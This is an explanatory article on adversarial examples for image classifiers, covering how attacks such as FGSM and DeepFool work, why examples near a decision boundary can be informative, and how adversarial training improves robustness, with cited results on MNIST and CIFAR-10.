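# Adversarial examples as training data: what examples near a decision boundary teach a network, and how adversarial training improves robustness

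## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a trained machine-learning model mislabels it. Adversarial training means making such examples while a model is still learning and training it on them with their correct labels. Spammers were already getting past simple filters in 2004 by adding harmless words to their messages, but current research began with neural networks that recognise images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that for every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. This was puzzling because the networks were otherwise accurate.

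### Classifiers, losses and boundaries

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns a label. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, and the probability of the chosen class is the network's confidence. With two classes, a single score f(x) is enough, and its sign determines the class. The simplest case is the linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, which multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds up the products and a constant b.

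The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x with correct label y. It grows as the model gives y less probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which describes how a small change in each one would alter the loss, and moves the parameters so that the loss falls. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes this gradient, can also hold the parameters fixed and differentiate with respect to the input. This gives the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, whose entry for each pixel is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Most attacks use the input gradient to change the pixels in ways that increase the loss.

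The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. With two classes, it is where the score f(x) equals 0; with more classes, it is where the two highest scores tie. An example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary, measured either by the score or by the distance in input space to the nearest point of the boundary. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger but leaves the boundary and all distances to it unchanged.

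Distance depends on how one measures a change r. The Euclidean norm, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The max norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate. Changing one pixel of a 28×28 image by 0.25 and changing all 784 by 0.25 both have a max norm of 0.25, but their Euclidean norms are 0.25 and 7. An attack's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change it may make, measured in the chosen norm. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the exact distance to the boundary for a linear classifier, which is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ in the Euclidean norm and |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ in the max norm, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

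Papers on adversarial examples often use three image datasets. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and researchers mostly use a version with 1,000 classes.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write c(x) for the true label of x and x′ for the changed input. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, set out three definitions of an adversarial example. The model's prediction on x′ must differ from its prediction on x in the first, from c(x′) in the second, and from c(x) in the third. For an accurate model, the three definitions are nearly equivalent if c(x′) = c(x). They call this the proximity assumption, meaning that a small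 enough change does not change the true label. The changed image keeps the original's label without being relabelled, so everything that follows about training on adversarial examples depends on that label being correct.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an 8-bit image already discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes that small. The paper also uses much larger changes, up to 0.25 of that range, on MNIST. It justifies them on the grounds that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. That argument is particular to MNIST, and using 0.25 on photographs would need a different one.

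Random noise causes fewer errors than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST digits with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, and it made no errors. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 on the same scale made it misclassify the digits every time. In another of their examples, noise of standard deviation 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

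An ordinary error, by contrast, occurs on an unaltered input, without anyone searching for a change that causes it. Other inputs, which Goodfellow and colleagues call "rubbish class" examples, have no right answer. They fed 10,000 samples of pure noise to a network trained on MNIST, and it assigned some digit a probability above one half on 98.35% of them. These examples reveal misplaced confidence, but they have no correct digit to use as a training label.

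### The smallest change that reaches a wrong class

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as an optimisation problem. Take an image x and pick a wrong class l. Then

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where f now returns a label and m is the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps the result a legal image. The answer is the closest image to x that the network places in class l.

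In general, nobody can compute exactly the smallest change r that makes a deep network give an image the label l, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" replaces the requirement that the network output l with a penalty. The method minimises c·|r| plus the loss for label l, using a standard numerical optimiser called L-BFGS, and searches over the constant c for a solution that the network does assign to l. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the global one), but network losses are not convex, so it gives an approximation. The approximation was good enough to make AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classify a random selection of ImageNet pictures as ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

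The L-BFGS search was slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it took more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network, while the method below took 180 milliseconds. The difference matters because training needs thousands of adversarial examples.

### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the problem round. Fix the size of the change first, and ask for the most damaging change of that size. Let g be the input gradient ∇ₓJ. For a small change r, the loss is approximately linear:

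J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g·r = J(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ.

Now limit r in the max norm, so that each rᵢ must lie between −ε and +ε. No coordinate uses up another's allowance, so one can maximise the terms one at a time. The best rᵢ is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ).

In the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under a Euclidean limit, the best change would instead point along the gradient g, and the loss would rise by ε‖g‖₂. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues derived both cases from one formula in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They also checked the approximation on CIFAR-10 networks and found that a network's vulnerability was nearly a function of its average gradient size, regardless of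 how they had trained it.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier whose score passes through a smooth curve to become a probability, FGSM is exact. For a deep network it is one step along a local approximation. As Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey, raising the loss does not guarantee a misclassification, and implementations also clip the result back into the legal pixel range. (Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of the same kind.)

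Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 on MNIST to make a simple softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of test images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On ImageNet, an ε of 0.007 was enough to make a network label an image of a panda as a gibbon.

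### Many small changes that add up

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and gives an example a score of +2, on the correct side of the boundary. (This ignores the legal pixel range for now.) Lowering each input with a positive weight by 0.25 and raising each input with a negative weight by 0.25 reduces the score by 0.0025 per input. Across all 1,000 inputs, the score falls by 2.5 to −0.5, which flips the prediction.

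If the signs are chosen at random instead, each coordinate still moves the score by 0.0025, but about half push it up and half push it down, so the net change is typically about 0.0025 × √1000, or 0.08. To cross the boundary, the noise would have to change the score by about 25 times that amount. The absolute weights sum to 10, so the max-norm distance to the boundary is 2/10 = 0.2. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can cross it with any budget above 0.2.

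Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the near-linearity of modern networks, which they say are built from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train. If n weights have average size m, a sign perturbation moves a linear score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to any one input stays at ε. Szegedy's group had guessed at the opposite cause, extreme non-linearity, with adversarial examples scattered through input space in tiny pockets. When Goodfellow's group moved an MNIST digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answers filled a long continuous stretch. Broad regions of error would also help to explain why these regions often overlap between models.

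Researchers accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether it explains real networks. The sharpest early criticism came from Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They point out that the perturbation's effect grows with n, but so does the score, if weights and pixels keep the same distributions. Under that condition, quadrupling the inputs in the example above raises the score from 2 to 8 and the sum of the absolute weights to 40, so the distance is still 0.2. Tanay and Griffin also enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The change per pixel needed to fool the classifier was nearly the same at both sizes.

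Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image has noise in its left half, and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise, so the only way to change its output is to change the right half visibly, to grey and beyond. This shows that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin attribute them instead to a boundary that separates the classes but is tilted, so that it passes close to the data in directions where the data barely vary.

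Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend a weaker version of the dimension argument. Networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, since standard practice sets their typical size proportional to 1/√n to keep the score steady. The effect of a sign perturbation therefore grows with √n, not n. If the example had 4,000 inputs and weights of 0.005, a budget of 0.25 would move the score by 5, twice as far as before rather than four times. They proved this scaling for untrained networks with common architectures. Then they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients still grew with √n and the networks became easier to fool.

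Enlarging images therefore harmed convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but not a linear classifier on two digits. The effect seems to depend on how a model spreads its weights over the extra inputs. Evidence from real photographs agrees with the CIFAR-10 result. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side and found attacks consistently easier at higher resolution. For one undefended classifier of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of images fell about tenfold from the smallest size to the largest. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

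There are other explanations for adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) see no consensus on the mechanism and suspect that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features can't all be kept separate. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the very high dimension of the set of inputs that a network accepts as belonging to a class. Whichever explanation is right, FGSM only requires the loss to be close to linear over a distance of ε.

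### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

Szegedy's attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its solutions lie just across the boundary. FGSM changes each coordinate by a fixed amount, even when a smaller change would work. In the 1,000-weight example, the minimal attack stops at 0.2 per coordinate, where the score is zero. An FGSM step of 0.25 takes the score to −0.5, and a step of 0.4 takes it to −2, as far on the wrong side of the boundary as the example started on the right side. A step of 0.1 is too small to reach the boundary.

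Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the gap on real networks. Their algorithm, DeepFool, treats the classifier as linear around the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes, usually within three rounds. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. For FGSM, they used the smallest single ε that fooled each network on 90% of images. On a standard MNIST network, the average perturbation, measured in the max norm relative to the brightest pixel, was 0.10 with DeepFool and 0.26 with FGSM. On one CIFAR-10 network, the averages were 0.008 and 0.024. Part of FGSM's excess comes from using one ε for every image, which pushes the images that start near the boundary furthest past it.

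On the boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can have a probability above one half. The maxout network's wrong answers on FGSM digits had an average confidence of 97.6%, so measured by confidence, most of these digits were also well inside the wrong region.

Larger perturbations also make the original label less reliable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled and tripled DeepFool's changes to MNIST digits and concluded that perturbations of that size can change the digit itself. Their example is a 1 that is starting to become a 7. Training a network to label such an image "1" would teach it something false.

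## Why a label near the boundary can teach more than one far from it

A correct label teaches a classifier almost nothing if every classifier that fits the training data would already predict it, as with a clear photograph of a frog. Researchers commonly measure how informative a label is by counting how many of the classifiers that fit all the previous labels it rules out, or by measuring how much it changes the parameters of the model in training. Both measures are often high for labels near the decision boundary, but they can also be high for wrong labels.

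### Finding a threshold with ten labels

Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and that the true rule labels x as 1 if it is at or above some threshold w, and as 0 otherwise. The learner knows the form of the rule but not w, and at first every value of w is equally likely. A label of 1 at x = 0.5 rules out all thresholds above 0.5, and a label of 0 rules out all the others, so either label halves the range of possible thresholds. The learner then asks for the label at the middle of the remaining range, which halves it again. After ten labels, the range is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024, wide.

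Suppose the learner gets labels for n random inputs instead. Only the highest input with label 0 and the lowest with label 1 matter, because w lies between them. To find the average gap between these two inputs, we can treat w as one more random point. The n + 1 points cut the line into n + 2 pieces with an average length of 1/(n + 2), and the gap consists of the two pieces on either side of w. Its average width is 2/(n + 2), which reaches 1/1024 when n is 2,046. Ten chosen labels therefore narrow the gap as much as about 2,000 random ones do on average, and twenty would narrow it as much as about two million.

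Labeling random inputs is inefficient because most of them fall where all the remaining candidates give the same label. Once the gap is 1/1024 wide, only about one random input in 1,024 lands inside it. An input's position inside the gap also matters. If a query splits the candidates into shares p and 1 − p, its label carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. This is one bit at the midpoint, 0.08 bits for a split of 1 to 99, and zero outside the gap.

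The best query is in the middle of the range where the threshold could still be, which may not be close to the true threshold, w. Someone who already knew w could convey it to the same precision with two labelled examples, one 1/2048 below it and one 1/2048 above. A learner doesn't have this information, so it can only look for examples near its current boundary, which helps to the extent that the boundary is already roughly right.

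### When choosing the inputs helps little

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled inputs a person should label next. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) starts with the threshold problem and then gives cases in which choosing the inputs saves almost no labels. In one of them, the inputs lie on a circle, and a straight line separates a negative arc from the positive rest. Suppose the negative arc holds 0.1% of the inputs and could be any one of 1,000 arcs that do not overlap. Each positive label then rules out only one arc. An even chance of finding the negative arc takes about 500 labels, so the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/δ for a target error rate δ, as it does with random labels.

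If the negative arc covers a third of the circle, the problem is easy again. Labeling a few random points turns up both classes, and two binary searches then locate the ends of the arc. The number of labels these searches need grows only with log(1/δ). The thin arc needed many more labels because it was hard to find any part of its boundary. A network that has trained on thousands of images per class has already found parts of the boundaries between its main classes, though perhaps not the boundary around a rare type of image within a class.

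Useful inputs may also be rare. In another of Dasgupta's examples, a small fraction τ of the unlabelled inputs would make the search fast, but the learner has to draw on the order of 1/τ inputs to find one of them. An algorithm that constructs its own inputs avoids this search through the data, but it may construct inputs that never occur.

All these results assume that every label is correct, and a single wrong label can make binary search fail. Suppose the true threshold is 0.3 and the first query, at 0.5, wrongly returns 0. The search then looks only above 0.5, where the correct label is always 1, so it closes in on 0.5 even if every later label is correct. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Querying each point three times and taking the majority raises that to 93%, but requires thirty labels.

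Repetition works less well if errors become more common near the boundary, which is likely where people find the images ambiguous. A label that is wrong 45% of the time carries about 0.007 bits, so roughly 140 such labels supply as much information as one reliable label. The inputs that would be most informative with reliable labels can therefore have the least reliable ones.

### Support vectors and virtual examples

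In a support vector machine, a type of classifier from the 1990s, the boundary depends only on the examples near it. In the simplest case, the machine separates two classes with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If the negative examples are at 1 and 2 on a number line and the positive examples are at 6 and 9, the boundary goes at 4, midway between 2 and 6. Moving the 9 to 900 doesn't move the boundary, but moving the 6 to 5 shifts it to 3.5.

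Real classes overlap, so the machine also tolerates some violations, at a price. Write m = y·f(x) for the score margin, with y equal to +1 or −1. An example with m of at least 1 costs nothing, and one below 1 costs more the lower it falls. The weights of the solution are a sum over examples,

w = Σ αⱼ yⱼ sⱼ,

where the sⱼ are the support vectors, the examples with a margin of 1 or less, and the αⱼ are positive numbers that training determines. The support vectors include any misclassified examples. As Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, point out, one could delete all the other training data, retrain, and get the same solution. One has to train on everything first, however, to learn which examples these are. Most such machines also transform the inputs before separating them, so "near the boundary" refers to the transformed space and not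 to pixel distances.

Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, used this property to make new training examples. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after it moves one pixel to the left, and their method applies such harmless changes only to the support vectors. Burges and Schölkopf tested it on MNIST. They trained ten machines on 60,000 images, one to pick out each digit. The machines had between 757 support vectors (for the digit 1) and 3,053 (for the digit 8). They then shifted each support vector by one pixel in four directions and trained ten new machines on the shifted copies, without any of the original images, so the new machine for the digit 1 had about 3,000 training examples.

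The error rate on 10,000 test digits fell from 1.4% to 1.0%. Nine of the ten machines made fewer errors, and the tenth made the same number. Total training time doubled, and so did the time to classify an image, because the new machines had about twice as many support vectors. Burges and Schölkopf did not report a machine trained on shifted copies of all 60,000 images. Their result therefore shows that shifted copies of about 1% to 5% of the images were enough to improve the classifier, but copies of the rest might have improved it further. Chapelle and Schölkopf later reported a method that beat virtual support vectors on digits by building the invariance into the machine's transformation of its inputs (*Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines*, 2001).

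The new examples inherit their labels, as adversarial examples do. For a one-pixel shift, nobody doubts that the inherited label is right.

### How much each example moves a network

Neural networks usually train with a loss that never drops to exactly zero, so every example keeps some influence. With two classes, the logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its gradient with respect to the parameters θ is

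−[1/(1 + eᵐ)] · ∇θ m.

The factor in square brackets is the example's gradient weight. It depends only on the margin:

| Score margin m | Gradient weight |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.993 |

About 75 examples at margin 5 move the parameters as much as one otherwise similar example on the boundary. Once a network has learnt most of its training set, most of its further change therefore comes from the few examples with small or negative margins.

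The weight keeps rising on the wrong side of the boundary, so misclassified examples get more weight than correctly classified ones close to it. Mislabelled examples get the most weight because a good model gives them strongly negative margins. If a frog is labelled "truck", for example, training pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer. The weight also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten turns a margin of 0.5 into 5 and cuts the weight from 0.38 to 0.007. In a deep network the other factor, ∇θ m, also differs between examples, so the weight alone does not determine the size of the update.

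With more than two classes, an error vector replaces the gradient weight. This vector is the predicted probabilities minus the correct values, which are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Its length, averaged over several briefly trained networks, is the EL2N score, which researchers use to rank training examples by difficulty.

### Using attacks to choose what to label

The smallest perturbation that an attack finds for an image gives an estimate of the image's distance to the boundary. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, ran DeepFool on a random pool of unlabelled images and asked for the labels of those that needed the smallest perturbation. They added each chosen image to the training set together with its adversarial version, under the same label, retrained the network, and repeated the process. (Goodfellow and colleagues had already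 compared adversarial training to active learning with a labeller that copies labels from nearby points.)

They compared this with random choice and with uncertainty sampling, which picks the images for which the network's output probabilities are most even. Quick-Draw is a set of doodles in four classes, and Shoe-Bag contains photographs of shoes and handbags. LeNet5 and VGG8 are small convolutional networks. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

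| Dataset and network | Labels | Smallest perturbation | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG8 | 100 | 84.3 | 45.6 | 69.8 |
| MNIST, VGG8 | 1,000 | 98.6 | 94.6 | 94.5 |
| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 100 | 84.2 | 52.8 | 78.3 |
| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 1,000 | 93.9 | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| Shoe-Bag, LeNet5 | 100 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| Shoe-Bag, LeNet5 | 1,000 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

On Quick-Draw, VGG8 came within half a percentage point of its full-data accuracy with 4,810 of a possible 444,971 labels. In most cases, images chosen using one network were also better than random ones for training another. MNIST images chosen with LeNet5 brought VGG8 to 97.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for random images. However, Quick-Draw images chosen with VGG8 were no better than random ones for training LeNet5.

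Uncertainty sampling is also meant to pick images near the boundary, but it estimates nearness from the network's output. With 100 labels, it did far worse than random selection on MNIST and Quick-Draw. Ducoffe and Precioso suggest that the top-ranked images are too similar, and they note that a network can be very confident about an image close to its boundary.

Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence that labels near the boundary teach more. First, the DeepFool method trained on two images for every label, the chosen image and its adversarial copy, and there was no run without the copies, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the choice of images. Second, core-set, a rival method that picks images to cover the whole dataset evenly, did almost as well. With 1,000 labels, core-set reached 97.9% on MNIST with VGG8 and 92.6% on Quick-Draw, and it was slightly ahead of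 the DeepFool method on Shoe-Bag with LeNet5.

### Boundary examples from a teacher network

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to match the class probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) added images near the teacher's decision boundary to this training. They start with an image of class b, pick another class k, and change the pixels to lower the teacher's score for b relative to its score for k. They stop as soon as the score for k is higher, when the image is just across the boundary. They discard the image if the teacher assigns it to a third class or if it has not crossed after ten steps.

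The teacher assigns nearly equal probabilities to b and k on these images, and the student learns to match them. This trains the student to place its boundary close to each image, where the teacher's boundary lies. Labelling each image with its original class, b, would instead push the student's boundary further away.

On CIFAR-10, the teacher had 92.55% accuracy, and a much smaller student reached 86.02% without distillation. Ordinary distillation raised the student's accuracy to 86.66%, and adding boundary images raised it to 87.32%. When Heo and colleagues replaced the boundary images with other altered images, accuracy was 86.73% with random noise, 86.95% with DeepFool and 87.06% with FGSM. These are averages over ten runs, with no reported spread. Random noise hardly helped, so the direction of the change matters. But FGSM images, which can land well past the boundary, gave more than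 half of the boundary images' gain over ordinary distillation. On harder datasets, the boundary images added less than one percentage point to ordinary distillation's accuracy.

Heo and colleagues also reduced the weight of the boundary images to zero three-quarters of the way through training, because accuracy fell if the images still had weight at the end.

The gain grew as the student's training data shrank from the full set to 20% of it. The teacher had trained on all of CIFAR-10, so its boundary images carried information that the student's small dataset lacked. The student also trained on ordinary images, so it never had to learn from hard cases alone.

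### Discarding easy examples, or hard ones

Data pruning, which trains a new model on only part of a labelled training set, can test what happens when hard examples replace easy ones. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses pruning for the perceptron, a linear classifier. In its model, a "teacher" perceptron labels P random inputs, each with N coordinates. A "probe" perceptron trains briefly on these data, and each example's margin under the probe measures its difficulty. A new perceptron then trains only on the hardest examples, those with the smallest margins.

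When P is large compared with N, keeping the hardest examples works better than keeping a random set of the same size. When P is small, keeping the hardest examples works worse than random, and it is better to keep the easiest. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples give coarse information about the boundary, while hard ones give fine detail, which helps little until the boundary's rough position is right.

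A simpler learner shows why. Let it estimate the teacher's direction by averaging y·x over its examples. Each y·x contains a part along the teacher's direction, equal to the example's distance from the true boundary, plus random parts in every other direction. Near the boundary, the useful part is almost zero. Suppose the learner keeps a fifth of a large set, and the examples it keeps are as many as the coordinates. With the easiest fifth, the average useful part is 1.75 and the learner ends up with an error rate of about 17%. With a random fifth the figures are 0.80 and 29%, and with the hardest fifth 0.13 and 46%, barely better than guessing. (The perceptron in the theory learns more efficiently than this, and can exploit hard examples once it has enough of them.)

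With plenty of data, the learner's direction is nearly right, so its boundary and the true one disagree only in a thin wedge, where a random example rarely falls. In the theory, the error from random data falls in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of training examples. If we keep only the hardest examples and shrink the fraction kept as the dataset grows, the error falls at least exponentially in the number kept. If the fraction stays fixed, the error eventually falls at the slow rate again. The theory's best case assumes that the probe, the model used to pick the hard examples, agrees exactly with the teacher, which provides the true labels. If the probe is imperfect, an example on its boundary may be far from the true boundary.

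Sorscher and colleagues then pruned CIFAR-10 by EL2N score and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the remaining examples. The best strategy again switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as the initial dataset grew.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) supports the switch for simple rules that either keep or discard each example. It proves that a slightly modified form of keeping the hard examples is optimal when there are many samples per dimension, and that keeping the easy ones is optimal when there are few. The experiments in *Data Pruning* (2026) also support Sorscher's advice, but at the most extreme levels of pruning, a random subset beat every scoring method. The paper concludes that training sets this small need a mix of easy and hard examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) had already argued that ranking examples by score is generally unsuitable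 for keeping 30% of the data or less.

A mislabelled example looks very hard, so when labels are noisy, the examples ranked hardest can be the least useful. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, *Data Pruning* reports that EL2N did about as well as an oracle that drops the mislabelled examples before any clean ones. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) studies a classifier that trains on a whole dataset and then prunes it. When the data form two overlapping clouds, one for each class, keeping only examples with large margins can beat training on everything, because those examples show most clearly where the centres of the clouds are. To handle noisy labels, the paper also proposes discarding the examples that the first classifier gets wrong, including some with the largest gradient weights.

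### The argument in premises

The case for training on examples near a boundary can be put as follows, for any source of examples:

1. The model already classifies most inputs correctly, so the classifiers that still fit its training data disagree mainly around the true boundary.
2. A correct label from that region rules out more of these classifiers, and changes the model more, than a correct label from a region where they all agree.
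3. Examples near the model's current boundary mostly lie in that region.
4. The labels on these examples are correct.
5. The examples differ enough from one another that each adds information.
6. The training set keeps enough easy examples to hold the boundary in roughly the right place.
7. Therefore, adding labelled examples near the model's boundary reduces its errors more than adding the same number from far away.

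## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training attacks the model throughout training, so the model keeps getting examples that it currently misclassifies or that are hard for it to classify, and no one has to collect or label new data.

### The training loop

One round of training has five steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples (x, y).
2. Hold the parameters θ fixed and attack the current model on each x, which gives a changed input x′ = x + δ within the budget ε.
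3. Give x′ the original label y.
4. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss on (x′, y) with respect to θ, and change θ so that the loss falls.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) describes a general version of this loop. In some variants, the update also uses the clean examples, or adversarial examples from earlier rounds. Szegedy and colleagues used both in 2013, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and repeatedly replacing part of the pool with new ones. A small MNIST network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

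They saw this improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues later found that perturbing the input usually worked better. When nothing limited the size of the hidden layers' outputs, their networks learnt to make them so large that a perturbation of fixed size had little effect.

The attack takes most of the computing time, because every attack step needs its own backpropagation pass. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* that a CIFAR-10 network took 55 minutes to train ordinarily and 2,027 minutes to train adversarially with ten attack steps. The attacks accounted for 1,813 of those minutes.

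### Why the examples have to be fresh

It would take much less computation to attack a finished model once, add the adversarial examples to its training set and retrain it. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) tested this approach. The retrained model withstood about 90% of the adversarial examples it had trained on, but new ones were easy to make.

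Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared the two approaches on Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained one logistic regression on data that included a fixed set of PGD examples and another on PGD examples made during training. Under attack with ε = 0.2, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 40.38% with the fixed examples and 72.54% with the examples made during training. The attack overturned 32.20% of the correct predictions of the model trained with fixed examples and 1.59% of the other model's.

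Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the model with fixed examples did worse than chance. This can happen when the perturbation reverses the relationship between an input coordinate and the class. Suppose a coordinate averages +0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class, so ordinary training gives it a positive weight. FGSM with ε = 0.25 then lowers the average to −0.15 in the positive class and raises it to +0.15 in the negative class. A model trained on these fixed examples learns a negative weight, which is wrong for ordinary inputs, and an attacker can exploit it by moving the coordinate the other way. With fresh examples, the perturbation reverses as soon as the weight changes sign, so the weight settles near zero.

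An attack can build on perturbations from earlier epochs (passes through the training data) instead of starting from scratch. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples from the three previous epochs kept more than 93% of their strength against the current model, so they stored each image's perturbation and improved it by one step per epoch. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, these one-step attacks raised the loss as much as an ordinary 12-step attack. Perturbations from the start of training soon became useless because the parameters were changing too fast, so the method periodically discards the stored perturbations and starts again.

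### The 2014 experiments on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

They set α to 0.5, which gives the clean and adversarial versions of each image equal weight. This was their first guess, and they tried no other value.

For a maxout network with dropout, adversarial training reduced the error on clean MNIST test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of only ten images in a test set of 10,000. Enlarging the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer without adversarial training made it overfit slightly and raised its error to 1.14%.

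Goodfellow and colleagues also changed when training stops. Training usually stops when the error on a held-out validation set no longer falls. With adversarial training, the error on the original validation images was almost flat while the error on adversarial versions of them was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. Four of five runs had an error of 0.77% and the fifth had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. The best earlier result for networks that don't use the arrangement of the pixels was 0.79%, which they call statistically indistinguishable from their own.

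The effect on adversarial examples was much larger. The table gives error rates on FGSM test digits with ε = 0.25 and includes two control networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size.

| Training | FGSM error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random value between −ε and +ε on each pixel | 90.4% | 97.8% |
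| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The adversarially trained network was still very confident when it was wrong. These figures also come from the one-step attack the network trained on, and a stronger attack can give a very different result.

### Why random noise does so little

Random input changes mostly cancel out in a linear score. In the earlier example with 1,000 weights and a score of 2, random changes of ±0.25 raise the average logistic loss only from 0.1269 to 0.1273, and they lower the loss in about half of all draws. FGSM changes of the same size raise the loss to 0.974 and the example's gradient weight, the factor that scales its effect on the parameters, from 0.12 to 0.62.

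Almost all the points within ε of a training image would teach the model nothing new, so adversarial training uses only the ones that are hardest for the model. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as hard-example mining among these noisy inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had made a similar comparison to hard-negative mining in computer vision, which searches the training set for examples whose correct label the model gives a low probability, and then trains more on those. That search can only find images already in the dataset, whereas an attack constructs new ones.

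Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training with active learning, but with a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby training images in place of a person. Copying provides labels without human work, so every training image can get a new query in every epoch. However, the rule also labels images that have become ambiguous, which a person could reject.

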